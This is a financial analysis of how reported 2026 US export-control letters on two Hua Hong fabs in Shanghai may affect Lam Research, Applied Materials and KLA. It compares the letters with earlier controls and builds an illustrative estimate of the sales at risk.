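MarketBeat's machine-written summary connects the letter with Huawei, not Hua Hong, but the analyst was probably asking about the Hua Hong order. Reuters had reported in March that Huawei planned to have AI chips made at Hua Hong, so the analyst could easily have described the restrictions as Huawei-related. The software may also have confused the two similar names. The analyst could have meant a separate letter about Huawei, but that would have meant passing over the previous day's news.

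If it was the same letter, KLA almost certainly had a copy, since its managers would have needed one to review it. The reported review is stronger evidence than Reuters's statement that KLA was "believed" to be a recipient, but it depends on the accuracy of an automated summary.

The estimate was also provisional. Management may not yet have known whether the letter covered spare parts, or machines made at KLA's factories in Singapore and Israel. It could still call the effect small if even a broad reading of the letter would cost KLA little, or if it had assumed a narrow one.

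Management was talking about KLA's total revenue, not its sales to Hua Hong. On the same call, executives said KLA was short of capacity and customers were already reserving production slots for 2027, so KLA, like Lam, could probably replace a lost Chinese order. The sales at risk at the two plants could therefore be considerably larger than the effect on guidance.

KLA did not give a figure for "fairly immaterial", but it has given one for earlier export controls. In December 2024 its chief financial officer, Bren Higgins, said that new restrictions would reduce 2025 revenue by about $500 million, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Giant KLA Predicts 20% Drop in China Sales for 2025* (2024). That was about 4% of KLA's actual 2025 revenue of $12.7 billion. Management presumably expected to lose much less than this in 2026, after reselling what it could.

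A smaller loss would have been hard to detect in the forecast. For the June quarter, KLA (2026) expected revenue of $3.575 billion, plus or minus $200 million, and adjusted earnings of $9.87 a share, plus or minus $1. Higgins has said KLA aims to turn 40% to 50% of additional revenue into operating profit. If the same proportion applied to lost revenue, losing $50 million of sales in the quarter would have cut earnings by roughly 13 to 16 cents a share, well within the forecast range.

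### China revenue before the order

KLA's revenue for the March quarter was $3.415 billion, 11% more than a year earlier. China accounted for $829.6 million of it, or 24.3%, according to KLA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Sales to China grew 5% over the year, but sales elsewhere grew faster, and Taiwan was a slightly larger market than China.

China's share of KLA's revenue was much higher for the nine months to March than for the March quarter alone, at 31.2%, or $3.09 billion. Subtracting the March quarter from the nine-month figure and dividing by two gives KLA's average quarterly China revenue for the previous two quarters. The same calculation works for the previous year.

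| Financial year | Average China revenue, September and December quarters | China share, those two quarters | China revenue, March quarter | China share, March quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $1.15bn | 39% | $793m | 26% |
| 2025–26 | $1.13bn | 35% | $830m | 24% |

KLA's China revenue in the March 2026 quarter was 27% below the average of the previous two quarters. The letters could not have caused this drop, because the quarter ended about three weeks before BIS sent them. There was a similar drop of 31% a year earlier. Two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, but 24.3% understates KLA's normal dependence on China.

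The dip also makes March a poor starting point for measuring the order's effect. China accounted for 33% of KLA's revenue in the financial year to June 2025, which implies sales there of roughly $870 million to $990 million in the last quarter of that year. KLA's sales to China therefore recovered in the spring of 2025, when no Hua Hong letters were in force, so a similar recovery in 2026 would not show that the order was harmless.

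KLA attributed the year's growth in China mainly to continued demand for "legacy" (older) nodes, though US export controls offset part of it. Fab 6 is officially a legacy fab, so the letters threatened the kind of sales that were supporting KLA's revenue. KLA records revenue by shipping destination, so its China figure, like Lam's, includes sales to foreign-owned plants there.

According to MarketBeat, KLA's management said in April that Chinese spending had been "fairly flat" for the last few years and would grow more slowly than the worldwide equipment market. If that forecast is right, China's share of KLA's revenue would probably fall even without the order.

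### What the quarterly report leaves out

KLA's quarterly report, published at most a day after the call, does not mention the letter. Its closest statement is a general warning that the Commerce Department may add more Chinese companies to the Entity List and "impose other end use or end user export restrictions". An is-informed letter could be such a restriction, but KLA describes these restrictions as something that could happen in the future.

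The letter does not appear elsewhere in the report either. The section on legal matters describes ordinary commercial and employment disputes. None of the 17 notes to the accounts covers events after 31 March, and the "other information" section contains only the share-trading plans of two officers. In the discussion of its results, KLA says that it continuously assesses the effect of government regulation, but it does not mention a new order.

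If MarketBeat's summary is right, KLA discussed a letter with analysts but left it out of its quarterly report. That Lam's and Applied's filings don't mention a letter is therefore poor evidence that they received no letter. It is somewhat better evidence that they did not expect a large loss, because US law generally requires companies to disclose one.

### What US law requires

Between quarterly reports, a listed company must file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, when certain events occur, such as a bankruptcy or a major acquisition. A new export licence requirement is not one of those events, even if it is important to the company. The company can report the requirement voluntarily, and it might have to file if the requirement led to an event that is covered, such as a large write-down of its assets.

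In its quarterly report, KLA must update its risk factors if they have changed materially and discuss known trends or uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. Accounting rules also require it to describe some events that occur after the quarter ends, if omitting them would mislead investors.

Most of this depends on what counts as "material". The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. There is no fixed percentage, though accountants often start from 5% when judging errors in financial statements. SEC staff warned them in 1999 not to rely on that figure alone.

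Five percent of KLA's forecast revenue for the June quarter would be about $179 million, more than a fifth of its China revenue in the March quarter. Losing half that amount at Hua Hong would matter a great deal to KLA's China business, but the company's lawyers might still reasonably decide that the loss did not need a separate disclosure.

Companies also have some protection when they stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a company's silence under a central part of the main securities fraud rule unless that silence makes something the company said misleading.

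KLA could still have faced an investor lawsuit if it had expected the letter to cause a large loss but described new restrictions only as a future possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California, where KLA has its headquarters, let investors proceed with a similar case against Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet had told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had already discovered a security flaw of the kind it warned about.

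KLA's silence in the filing is consistent with what its managers said on the call, but it adds little to their answer because the company was still reviewing the letter and its lawyers had only a few days to consider it. KLA acknowledged in the same filing that export controls had already harmed its business, so its warning about future restrictions is less hypothetical than its wording suggests.

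### Customs holds and returned deposits

Some of that harm may have come from the customs holds on products bound for China. Those holds arose from questions about who the customer is and what the product can do, which an is-informed letter settles in advance.

KLA does not say when the holds happened or which customers they affected, so it is unclear whether any involved Hua Hong before April. It warns that the held products might not clear quickly, or might need a licence. A hold can push a sale into a later quarter or cause the customer to cancel, so KLA's China revenue could fall and recover without any change in the rules. US customs officers can stop only goods that pass through the United States, so they could not stop a machine that KLA sent directly from Singapore to Shanghai.

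KLA has had to return deposits to Chinese customers, but its balance sheet gives only company-wide totals for deposits. Deposits due to be settled within a year fell from $636 million at the end of June 2025 to $411 million at the end of March 2026. Refunds may explain some of the fall, but ordinary deliveries may too, since a deposit becomes part of the payment once KLA supplies the machine. KLA does not separate the two or say how much of the money came from China.

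About three weeks before the letters, KLA held $421 million in deposits from customers worldwide, including longer-term deposits. Any refund to Hua Hong could not have exceeded that total plus any deposits received in April, and it was probably much smaller. A refund would reduce KLA's cash but not its reported revenue, because KLA had not yet counted the deposit as a sale.

KLA could also have gone without full payment for machines that reached Fab 6 shortly before the letters. Customers generally pay KLA 70% to 90% of the price within 30 to 60 days of shipment and the rest within 30 days of accepting the machine. If the letter stopped KLA from sending parts or engineers to finish an installation, Huali could withhold the last 10% to 30%. It is unclear from Reuters's account whether the order covered those parts and engineers.

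### Results after the order

KLA beat the midpoint of its revenue guidance in both quarters after the letters. The June-quarter results are in KLA's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the September-quarter results are in KLA (2026), and the December forecast is in EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026).

KLA split its shares 10-for-1 on 11 June, so its March-quarter earnings, originally $9.12 a share, appear below as $0.91. Both figures follow standard US accounting rules, without the company's adjustments.

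| Quarter ending | Revenue guidance | Revenue | Growth on the year | Earnings per share, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $3.35bn ± $150m | $3.42bn | 11% | $0.91 |
| June 2026 | $3.575bn ± $200m | $3.66bn | 15% | $1.04 |
| September 2026 | $4.0bn ± $200m | $4.14bn | 29% | $1.18 |
| December 2026 | $4.7bn ± $200m | | | |

If KLA meets the midpoint of its December-quarter guidance, its 2026 revenue will be about $15.9 billion. In April, management had agreed with an analyst's estimate of roughly $15 billion, which supposedly already allowed for the letter. With about $900 million in additional revenue, almost any plausible loss of sales to two Chinese plants would be hard to see in the total.

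These totals cover the whole company, so they do not show what happened in China. On the July call, Higgins gave no China figure and referred listeners to KLA's shareholder letter and slides for revenue by region. Neither he nor the chief executive, Rick Wallace, mentioned Hua Hong or a Commerce Department letter, even when answering questions.

Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen asked why KLA was not growing faster than the equipment market, and suggested that changing restrictions on customers or a lack of capacity might be the reason. Higgins blamed the long wait for some components, which had limited shipments in the first half of the year. He later told another analyst that "if we could have built more, we could ship more". That supports the idea that KLA could replace lost Chinese orders, since its problem was making enough machines.

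Some of the order's effect would take longer to reach KLA's results. Higgins said customers were waiting about 12 months for a typical machine and 18 to 24 months for certain products, so a machine that Huali would have ordered in May 2026 might not have produced revenue until the spring of 2027 or later. The June and September quarters could therefore include losses on machines Huali had already ordered, but few of the losses on purchases it could no longer make.

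This matters most for Fab 8a, which was probably still unfinished. KLA had a backlog of about $12.5 billion at the end of June, or roughly nine months of revenue at the rate it forecast for the September quarter, so even the later losses might not leave a gap in its production schedule.

Higgins acknowledged that KLA had lost business in China because of restrictions. He said several competitors could ship to Chinese plants that KLA could not supply, and that KLA would have gained more market share if it could have competed there. The Hua Hong letters could have this effect because they bind only the companies that receive them. But Higgins did not name the plants or say when KLA lost access to them, and the controls that BIS has imposed since 2022 could explain his remark equally well.

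## Earlier controls: the losses forecast and the sales that followed

KLA gave no figure for the effect of the Hua Hong order. For earlier export controls, all three companies published dollar forecasts, which can be compared with their later sales in China.

Forecast losses can't be compared exactly with later sales. A forecast loss is the difference between what a company expects to sell under a new rule and what it would have sold without the rule. The company later reports its actual sales, but there is no record of the sales that the rule prevented.

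### The letters and rules of 2022

In 2022 BIS wrote to Lam, Applied and KLA to restrict shipments to advanced Chinese plants, much as it reportedly did for Hua Hong four years later. General rules followed on 7 October. They covered equipment for making logic chips at 14 to 16 nm or better, flash storage with 128 or more layers, and 18 nm memory, according to TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022). The companies made their dollar forecasts after the rules came out, so the forecasts don't show what the letters alone would have cost.

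The restrictions also affected machines that Chinese plants had already installed. Archer said Lam had "ceased shipments and support as required". AJOT's *Chip industry braces for "heavy blow" from China export curbs* reported that all three toolmakers had begun withdrawing or were preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory, China's most advanced memory chip maker.

In Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2022), Archer estimated that the restrictions would cost Lam $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales of machines, spare parts and service in calendar 2023. Lam's sales in China were about $1.5 billion in the September 2022 quarter. At that pace, the forecast loss was roughly a third to two-fifths of its annual sales there.

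Five days after the rules came out, Applied Materials (2022) forecast that they would reduce its sales by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, in a quarter with less than three weeks left, and by a similar amount in the next quarter. But it cut its sales forecast by only about $250 million, from $6.65 billion to $6.4 billion, so its other business must have been doing better than planned. In November it forecast sales of $6.70 billion for the following quarter, even after subtracting the expected loss, which was slightly more than it had forecast for the October quarter before the rules.

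Lam's China business shrank in early 2023, but China provided more than 40% of its revenue in the second half of that year. In the September 2025 quarter, Lam's revenue from China was $2.29 billion, about 50% more than in the last quarter before the rules.

The other two companies also came to depend more on China. At Applied, China's share of revenue peaked at 45% in the quarter ending January 2024. At KLA, it rose from 27% in the financial year ending June 2023 to 43% the year after. Part of that rise came from a fall of about 7% in KLA's total revenue, but its China sales still grew by around half in dollars.

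### What Chinese chipmakers bought instead

The 2022 rules restricted equipment for advanced production but left most older technology unrestricted. Chinese chipmakers could still buy deposition, etching and inspection machines for 28 nm and older processes, and they bought many. Applied's Dickerson said in November 2025 that China's share of global spending on wafer fab equipment had been approaching 40%.

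Hill attributed the high spending to China's efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. He also said new Chinese customers kept appearing, which made the market hard to predict. Applied had expected a slowdown in China, and Hill admitted on its November 2025 call that it had been "wrong for two years in a row".

Along with mature-node chips, sales to some Chinese makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, added to the growth in Applied's China business. These companies could still buy American machines until BIS tightened the rules in December 2024, and Hill said Applied had shipped them a significant amount that year.

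Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share. In October 2022 Archer expected worldwide equipment spending to fall by more than 20% in 2023, largely because memory makers were cutting back. When customers in South Korea or the United States spend less, China's share rises even if Chinese customers don't buy more.

Fear of further restrictions may also have brought some purchases forward. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, suggested to Applied's managers that Chinese customers usually rushed to buy ahead of a ban. If he was right, the controls temporarily increased the toolmakers' sales, but some of those sales would have happened later anyway.

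### The sales the companies still lost

This growth might have been larger without the controls. Dickerson said that in 2024 American restrictions kept Applied out of around 10% of China's equipment market, mainly advanced logic and Chinese-owned flash memory plants. New rules in December 2024 and January 2025 then closed the Chinese DRAM market and "some of the ICAPS market", the mostly mature-node business, raising the closed share to well over 20%. Suppliers from other countries did not face the same restrictions and could take the orders.

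TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025), which relies on Reuters, makes the restrictions sound much broader than Dickerson did. It reports him as saying that Applied could no longer supply any of China's mature-node market, but he had said "some of" it. Applied later forecast growth from 28 nm plants in China in 2026.

China accounted for 28% of Applied's systems and services revenue in the financial year to October 2025, or about $7.6 billion. If a fifth of the Chinese market was closed to Applied, and it would have sold as well there as in the other four-fifths, it missed roughly $1.9 billion of sales that year. The true figure could be higher, because Applied has a particularly large share of DRAM equipment, or lower, if Chinese companies bought extra mature-node machines because they couldn't get advanced ones.

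Applied's China revenue did fall that year, from $10.1 billion to $8.5 billion, but its revenue from the rest of the world rose by $2.8 billion and its total revenue grew 4% (Applied Materials, 2025). Its DRAM sales were about level because customers outside China bought roughly 50% more.

The same controls can also affect the three companies differently, so a loss at one is a poor basis for estimating the loss at another. On Applied's November 2025 call, an analyst from the investment bank Needham pointed out that the China revenue of Applied's closest American rival was growing by about 20% that year while Applied's was shrinking by more than 10%. Dickerson replied that Applied had lost a lot of DRAM business and sold little to the foreign-owned flash memory plants in China, which were still buying.

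KLA forecast that it would lose $500 million because of the December 2024 rules, and that its China sales would fall by about 20% in 2025. But in the second half of that year, they were only about 2% lower than a year earlier. China's share of KLA's revenue fell to 33% in the financial year to June 2025, mostly because sales elsewhere grew quickly. KLA may still have lost the $500 million if other Chinese customers bought more than it had expected.

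Part of the cost of the controls is lower profit margins. When Lam forecast a lower gross margin for the December 2022 quarter, Bettinger said the company had "lost more profitable business from the China region". A toolmaker that replaces a Chinese order with one from elsewhere may therefore still earn less.

### The Affiliates Rule and the two $600 million forecasts

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to close a gap in the Entity List. A listed company could set up or buy a subsidiary under another name, and the subsidiary could often keep buying American equipment because it was not itself listed. The rule's 50% ownership test closed this gap, but toolmakers had to work out which of their customers it covered.

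Applied Materials published its $600 million forecast three days later, which counted parts and services as well as machines. Lam Research (2025) gave the same figure on 22 October. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two forecasts cover different products and different twelve-month periods.

Both companies expected the losses to come early. Applied expected to lose $110 million in the last four weeks of its financial year, more than twice the rate implied by $600 million a year. Bettinger said the newly restricted customers' spending would have been concentrated in the first half of 2026. Both companies seem to have been counting orders they already had or expected soon, so the figures are more reliable as estimates of losses in the first few months than of a permanent loss.

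BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after issuing it. The table shows what then happened to each forecast.

| Company and period | Loss forecast in October 2025 | After the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, quarter to October 2025 | $110m | Applied planned to ship the goods in the next quarter |
| Applied, financial year to October 2026 | $600m | Applied put the sales back into its plans for the year |
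| Lam, quarter to December 2025 | About $200m | China revenue came in slightly above Lam's expectations |
| Lam, calendar 2026 | About $600m | Lam expected roughly flat China revenue |

Applied could recover the $110 million quickly because it had already built the machines. It had not been building the rest because it did not know whether it would be allowed to ship them. Hill said the company would have to arrange parts and agree delivery dates with customers, and would spread the sales through the year. Arcuri asked whether customers might buy more than $600 million now that they had another chance, but Hill would not go beyond the original figure.

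Lam's revision is harder to trace. In *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, the transcript of Lam's January 2026 call, Bettinger said that China's 35% share of December-quarter revenue was slightly higher than expected because of the rule change and the resulting timing of shipments. Total revenue was $5.34 billion, $140 million above the midpoint of a forecast that had allowed for the $200 million loss. Some of that $140 million probably came from the restored Chinese sales, but Lam did not say how much.

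In October, Archer warned that investment by Chinese-owned chipmakers would fall in 2026, but on the January call he described China as "flattish" for the year. Lam still expected China's share of its sales to fall because sales elsewhere were growing faster. The restored $600 million may have helped improve the outlook, but stronger demand from other Chinese customers could also explain the change.

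Applied and Lam each made their $600 million forecast six months before the April letters, for an ownership rule that BIS soon suspended, so the forecasts don't measure the cost of the Hua Hong order. Neither company named the customers involved.

### The extension of November 2026

The one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that extended it to 10 January 2027. The companies therefore did not have to stop the affected shipments in November, but as of early December the suspension had only about five weeks left.

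The new date is also the end date of a wider trade truce between the United States and China, reached in Busan, South Korea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce would continue until 10 January while the two governments discussed a larger deal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

China extended its side of the arrangement on the day the American extension took effect, prolonging its export-control waivers by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, links the Chinese measures to Washington's decision on affiliates. The future of the Affiliates Rule therefore depends partly on trade talks. There is no public evidence that the Hua Hong letters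 are part of the truce, which was in force when BIS sent them.

If the Affiliates Rule returned in January, Applied and Lam would need new estimates. Applied's financial year 2026 has already ended, and the calendar year in Lam's forecast would be over. The affected customers have had more than a year to buy machines and may need fewer now. BIS could also change the rule, since it has said it will consider public comments on it in later rulemaking.

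### How the April 2026 order differs

The April order appears much narrower than the two earlier restrictions. The 2022 rules applied to advanced plants across China, and the Affiliates Rule applied to majority-owned subsidiaries of many listed parties. The Hua Hong letters reportedly cover two plants belonging to one customer, so the loss should be smaller unless Hua Hong was planning exceptionally large purchases for those plants.

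But the letters may be stricter for those two plants, because Fab 6 may not be able to switch to buying mature-node machines as other Chinese chipmakers did after October 2022.

Applied also had more freedom to say nothing about the April letters, which were private, than about the Affiliates Rule, which was public and which investors could be expected to ask about. In October 2025 Applied disclosed that it expected the rule to reduce its quarterly revenue by less than 2%.

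The market was also much stronger in 2026. Lam made its 2022 forecast just before a severe downturn, when other buyers for machines meant for China would have been hard to find. In January 2026 Bettinger said the industry seemed to be "sold out for most of what it's supplying".

At that point, though, he and Archer said the main constraint was a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their equipment. A customer without clean-room space could not immediately use a machine Lam had withheld from Hua Hong. Another buyer would have been easier to find later in the year, when equipment was also scarce.

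## Estimating the sales at risk at the two plants

The only public estimate of the order's cost comes from one of Reuters's unnamed sources, who said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales but didn't say how many billions or over how many years. The source thought such losses especially likely if the companies were supplying a plant that was under construction or retooling to make more advanced chips. In The Standard's copy of the story, the estimate covers "US chip equipment companies and other suppliers", so it could include sellers of chemicals, gases and parts as well as Lam, Applied and KLA.

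The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026) attributes the warning to the suppliers, and BTW Media puts the possible loss at "tens of billions of dollars". Neither gives a source for its version, so the evidence is still one person's rough estimate.

### The upper limit

In the last quarter before the order, Lam sold $1.99 billion in China, Applied $2.09 billion and KLA $0.83 billion, for a total of about $4.9 billion. At that rate, annual sales would be $19.6 billion, but much of that is unrelated to Hua Hong. Excluding display equipment and other non-chip sales from Applied's figure lowers the quarterly total to about $4.65 billion, or $18.6 billion a year.

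Memory makers account for another part. *China Semicap*, a note from the research firm Bernstein (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that chipmakers in China will spend $58 billion on wafer fab equipment in 2026. Of this, $24.3 billion would go to advanced logic, $18.0 billion to mature logic, $14.4 billion to memory and only $1.3 billion to foreign-owned plants.

Logic chips therefore make up about 73% of the forecast. If the three companies' sales followed the same pattern, Chinese logic plants would buy about $13.6 billion a year from them. For the halt to cost the three companies $2 billion in one year, the two Hua Hong plants would have to account for about 15% of those purchases, even though one of the plants is probably unfinished.

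### What Hua Hong is spending, and where

Fab 8a has no public budget. The best clue to spending at Fab 6 is in Reuters' *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips* (2026). In December 2025, Hua Hong Semiconductor announced plans to buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) for technological upgrades and research there. Reuters did not say how much of the money was for Fab 6. Even if Huali spent all of it on equipment for that plant and bought a quarter of the equipment from the three American companies, they would receive only about $275 million.

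Hua Hong's larger known projects are in Wuxi, about 100 km from Shanghai. A few months after the October 2022 export rules, the South China Morning Post reported that Hua Hong and two partners had agreed to build a $6.7 billion plant there for 65, 55 and 40 nm chips. TrendForce reported that all the process equipment for this plant, Fab 9, had arrived by the end of June 2026. Hua Hong was also investing in a third Wuxi project, with registered capital of about $4.17 billion.

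Neither Wuxi project belongs to Huali, and Reuters did not report that the letters covered either one. As reported, the order therefore still lets American toolmakers compete for these two projects, the largest at Hua Hong whose cost has been published.

If the three American companies receive a quarter of a plant's equipment budget, Hua Hong would have to spend $8 billion in one year at Fab 6 and Fab 8a for them to lose $2 billion. For comparison, *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) lists a 2026 spending forecast of more than $8 billion for all of SMIC's plants. Lam, Applied and KLA alone are therefore unlikely to lose "billions" in a single year, but they could over several years.

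### The inputs for a capacity-based estimate

A plant's equipment budget is roughly its monthly wafer capacity multiplied by the equipment cost per wafer of that capacity. Multiplying the budget by the three companies' share of the spending gives a rough estimate of their sales at risk. The calculation below is illustrative and does not come from any company or analyst.

The capacity of Fab 6's 7 nm line is the best-documented input. Reuters reported that Huali planned to process "a few thousand" wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more later. One of Reuters' sources said the Chinese chip designer Biren was already using the line to make prototypes. The low and middle cases use 3,000 and 5,000 wafers a month, and the high case uses 10,000 to allow for the later expansion.

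The capacity of Fab 8a is a guess. New Chinese plants can be large. TrendForce reports that Nexchip, another Chinese foundry, plans one for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm. But Huali might start with a small line, especially if it is still learning to make 7 nm chips. The three cases use 5,000, 15,000 and 40,000 wafers a month.

There is also no published equipment cost for a Chinese 7 nm line, so the estimate has to start from an older process. Hua Hong's $6.7 billion plant in Wuxi has a planned capacity of 83,000 wafers a month, which works out at about $81 million per thousand. (*Fab Tracker February 2026* lists only 30,000 wafers beside the same $6.7 billion. That is probably the capacity still to be added, since TrendForce reported that the machines for all 83,000 were already in the building.)

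Some of the $81 million pays for land, construction and the clean room. If three-quarters pays for equipment, the machines cost about $60 million per thousand wafers. A 7 nm line needs far more machines for the same output, particularly in China, where chipmakers print some layers repeatedly and so need extra deposition, etching and measurement. The three cases therefore use two, three and four times the Wuxi figure.

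The three companies' sales give an estimate of their share of the spending. They sold about $3.3 billion of new chipmaking machines in China in the quarter before the order, assuming that services and customer support make up the same share of their revenue there as elsewhere. At that rate, they would sell $13.4 billion a year, or 23% of the $58 billion market that Lin and colleagues forecast.

Lam, Applied and KLA's share at the two Hua Hong plants could be lower, because Huali developed its 7 nm process with help from a Chinese equipment maker. It could also be higher, because the extra deposition, etching and measurement is the kind of work their machines do. Chinese suppliers still have a minority of the market. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites a Chinese research firm that put their share of new equipment sales at about 23%, close to the 26% that Lin and colleagues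 forecast.

Parts and service for the machines already in Fab 6 are a separate, recurring source of income. Under the same assumption about services, the three companies earn about $5.2 billion a year from parts and service in China. This figure is somewhat too high because Lam's customer support includes some new equipment. Fab 6 is one of seven Hua Hong Group plants, and SMIC and the memory makers have many more, so Fab 6 probably accounts for a few percent of the $5.2 billion at most. In the low case, this loss is zero because the letters may not cover maintenance.

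| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm capacity at Fab 6, wafers a month | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Capacity of Fab 8a, wafers a month | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Equipment cost per 1,000 wafers a month | $120m | $180m | $240m |
| Three companies' share of equipment spending | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Fab 6's share of their parts and service income in China | 0% | 2% | 4% |

### Low, middle and high cases

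In the middle case, the 7 nm line at Fab 6 would need $900 million of equipment (5 × $180 million), and the three companies would supply a quarter of it, or $225 million. Equipping Fab 8a would cost $2.7 billion, of which the three companies would receive $675 million.

The table shows the potential loss in the first year if Huali buys all the Fab 6 line's equipment that year and spreads its Fab 8a purchases evenly over three years. Each company's share of the loss is proportional to its chip-related sales in China. The percentages are based on each company's revenue over the last four reported quarters, which was about $26.1 billion at Lam and $14.5 billion at KLA. At Applied it was $34.45 billion, according to *Chip Equipment Stocks Just Got a Big 2027 Forecast From Applied Materials* (Ehsan, 2026).

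| Sales at risk in the first year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retooling at Fab 6 | $54m | $225m | $840m |
| New capacity at Fab 8a | $30m | $225m | $1,120m |
| Parts and service at Fab 6 | $0 | $105m | $210m |
| Total | $84m | $555m | $2,170m |
| Share of Lam's yearly revenue | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of Applied's yearly revenue | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Share of KLA's yearly revenue | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

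Over three years, the total would be about $0.1 billion in the low case, $1.2 billion in the middle case and $4.8 billion in the high case. The Reuters source's "billions" therefore fits the high case, or a point between the middle and high cases if other American suppliers also lose sales. With every other input at its middle value, Fab 8a would need a capacity of about 32,000 wafers a month for the three companies to lose $2 billion over three years. That is a plausible size for a finished plant, but Huali might take longer than three years to fill it.

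The estimate depends most on the size of Fab 8a. Changing it from the low to the high value, with everything else at the middle value, moves the first-year total from $405 million to $930 million. The same change in the companies' share moves the total from $375 million to $735 million, and the equipment cost and the capacity of the Fab 6 line each have a slightly smaller effect. Less public information is available about Fab 8a than about Fab 6. A reliable report of Fab 8a's planned capacity would narrow the range more than a better figure for the cost of 7 nm equipment.

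investingLive reported that analysts saw KLA as more insulated than the other two, without naming the analysts or giving numbers. The table suggests that KLA would lose the least in dollars, but about the same share of its revenue as Applied. This result follows from dividing the loss by current sales in China. KLA could lose more if a plant starting a new process bought an unusually large amount of inspection equipment.

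### Sales the companies might have lost anyway

These totals may include some sales that older rules had stopped before the April letters. American companies needed a licence to supply any Chinese plant they knew, or had reason to know, was making advanced logic chips. Reuters published its story about the 7 nm line on 15 March, more than a month before the letters. A careful export lawyer might have held shipments for that line from then on, in which case the letters stopped little of the retooling business.

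The letters would still have blocked sales for 28 nm production at Fab 6, and the estimate does not count these separately. Huali has not published an expansion plan for its 28 nm lines, and a running plant mostly buys a few machines at a time, as replacements or additions. If Huali had intended a large 28 nm expansion, the low and middle cases would be too small.

### How the estimate compares with company forecasts

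The high case looks too high for the first year. It implies that Lam would lose about $930 million, but Lam had expected to lose only $600 million in 2026 from the Affiliates Rule, which covered many more customers. The middle case, in which Lam loses about $240 million, fits that forecast better.

KLA's comments are also evidence against a large early loss. In the high case, KLA would lose about $390 million, not much less than the $500 million it announced after the December 2024 rules. But in April 2026, KLA's managers called the effect of the letter "fairly immaterial", and Lin and colleagues also reported that KLA expected minimal impact from additional US export bans. The middle case, a loss of about $100 million, would fit that description better.

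But KLA's managers were talking about 2026, and with waiting times of about a year, most of the lost sales at Fab 8a would come later. So they could have been right even if Fab 8a was going to be a large plant.

Bernstein gave no estimate for Hua Hong in its note of 21 May, about a month after the letters. The note raised Bernstein's forecast for equipment spending in China in 2026 from $55 billion to $58 billion, with most of the increase coming from memory makers. A loss of around $555 million would be about 1% of that market, small enough that an ordinary forecast revision could mask it.

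### Selling the machines to someone else

All these figures are gross losses. The companies' total revenue falls by less if they can sell the same machines elsewhere, and conditions for doing so were good in 2026.

In July, KLA raised its forecast for worldwide equipment spending in 2026 from more than $140 billion to the low $150 billions. JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur counted this as KLA's fourth increase of the year. Lam's forecast rose similarly. KLA's July revision added more than $10 billion in expected spending, around five times the first-year loss in the high case, though the three companies would receive only part of that spending.

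Forecasts for 2027 were higher still. EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) reports the outlook Lam gave in October. Applied's Dickerson expected growth of more than 30%, and on 2 December he told a conference that "we're planning for a higher number than that", as Ehsan reported. Equipment makers have an interest in optimistic forecasts, and KLA's Wallace told analysts in July that "we are not very good at forecasting". But orders were firm enough that KLA was discussing deliveries for the second half of 2027.

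Much of this demand comes from outside China. Lin and colleagues expected equipment spending in the rest of the world to grow by 25% in 2026 and 20% in 2027, and foreign suppliers' sales in China to stay at around $43 billion to $44 billion a year.

A toolmaker can give Huali's place in the production queue to another customer. KLA's Higgins said the company already did a lot of "juggling" of deliveries as customers' plans changed. Older equipment also had buyers. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, reported in August that both new and used machines were becoming scarce.

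If the companies could resell nine-tenths of the machines but could not replace the parts and service income, their first-year loss in the middle case would fall from $555 million to about $150 million, or 0.2% of their combined revenue. In the high case, it would fall from about $2.2 billion to $0.4 billion.

Parts and service would then make up $105 million of the $150 million. They are the smallest item in the middle case before resale and the largest after it, because a maintenance contract for Fab 6 has no other buyer. The companies can send engineers and spare parts to other plants, but those plants would probably have bought the service anyway. The companies' actual revenue may therefore depend more on whether the letters cover maintenance than on the size of Fab 8a.

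### When resale does not make up the loss

A machine set up for Huali's 7 nm line may suit few other customers, since plants elsewhere use newer lithography and need fewer repeated steps. The toolmaker might have to rebuild it or sell it at a discount. The shortage of clean rooms could also continue to limit resale. EconoTimes reported in October that the shortage might still hold the industry back in 2027.

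A company that resells the tools could still run short of cash for a few months if it has to return Huali's deposit before the next buyer pays.

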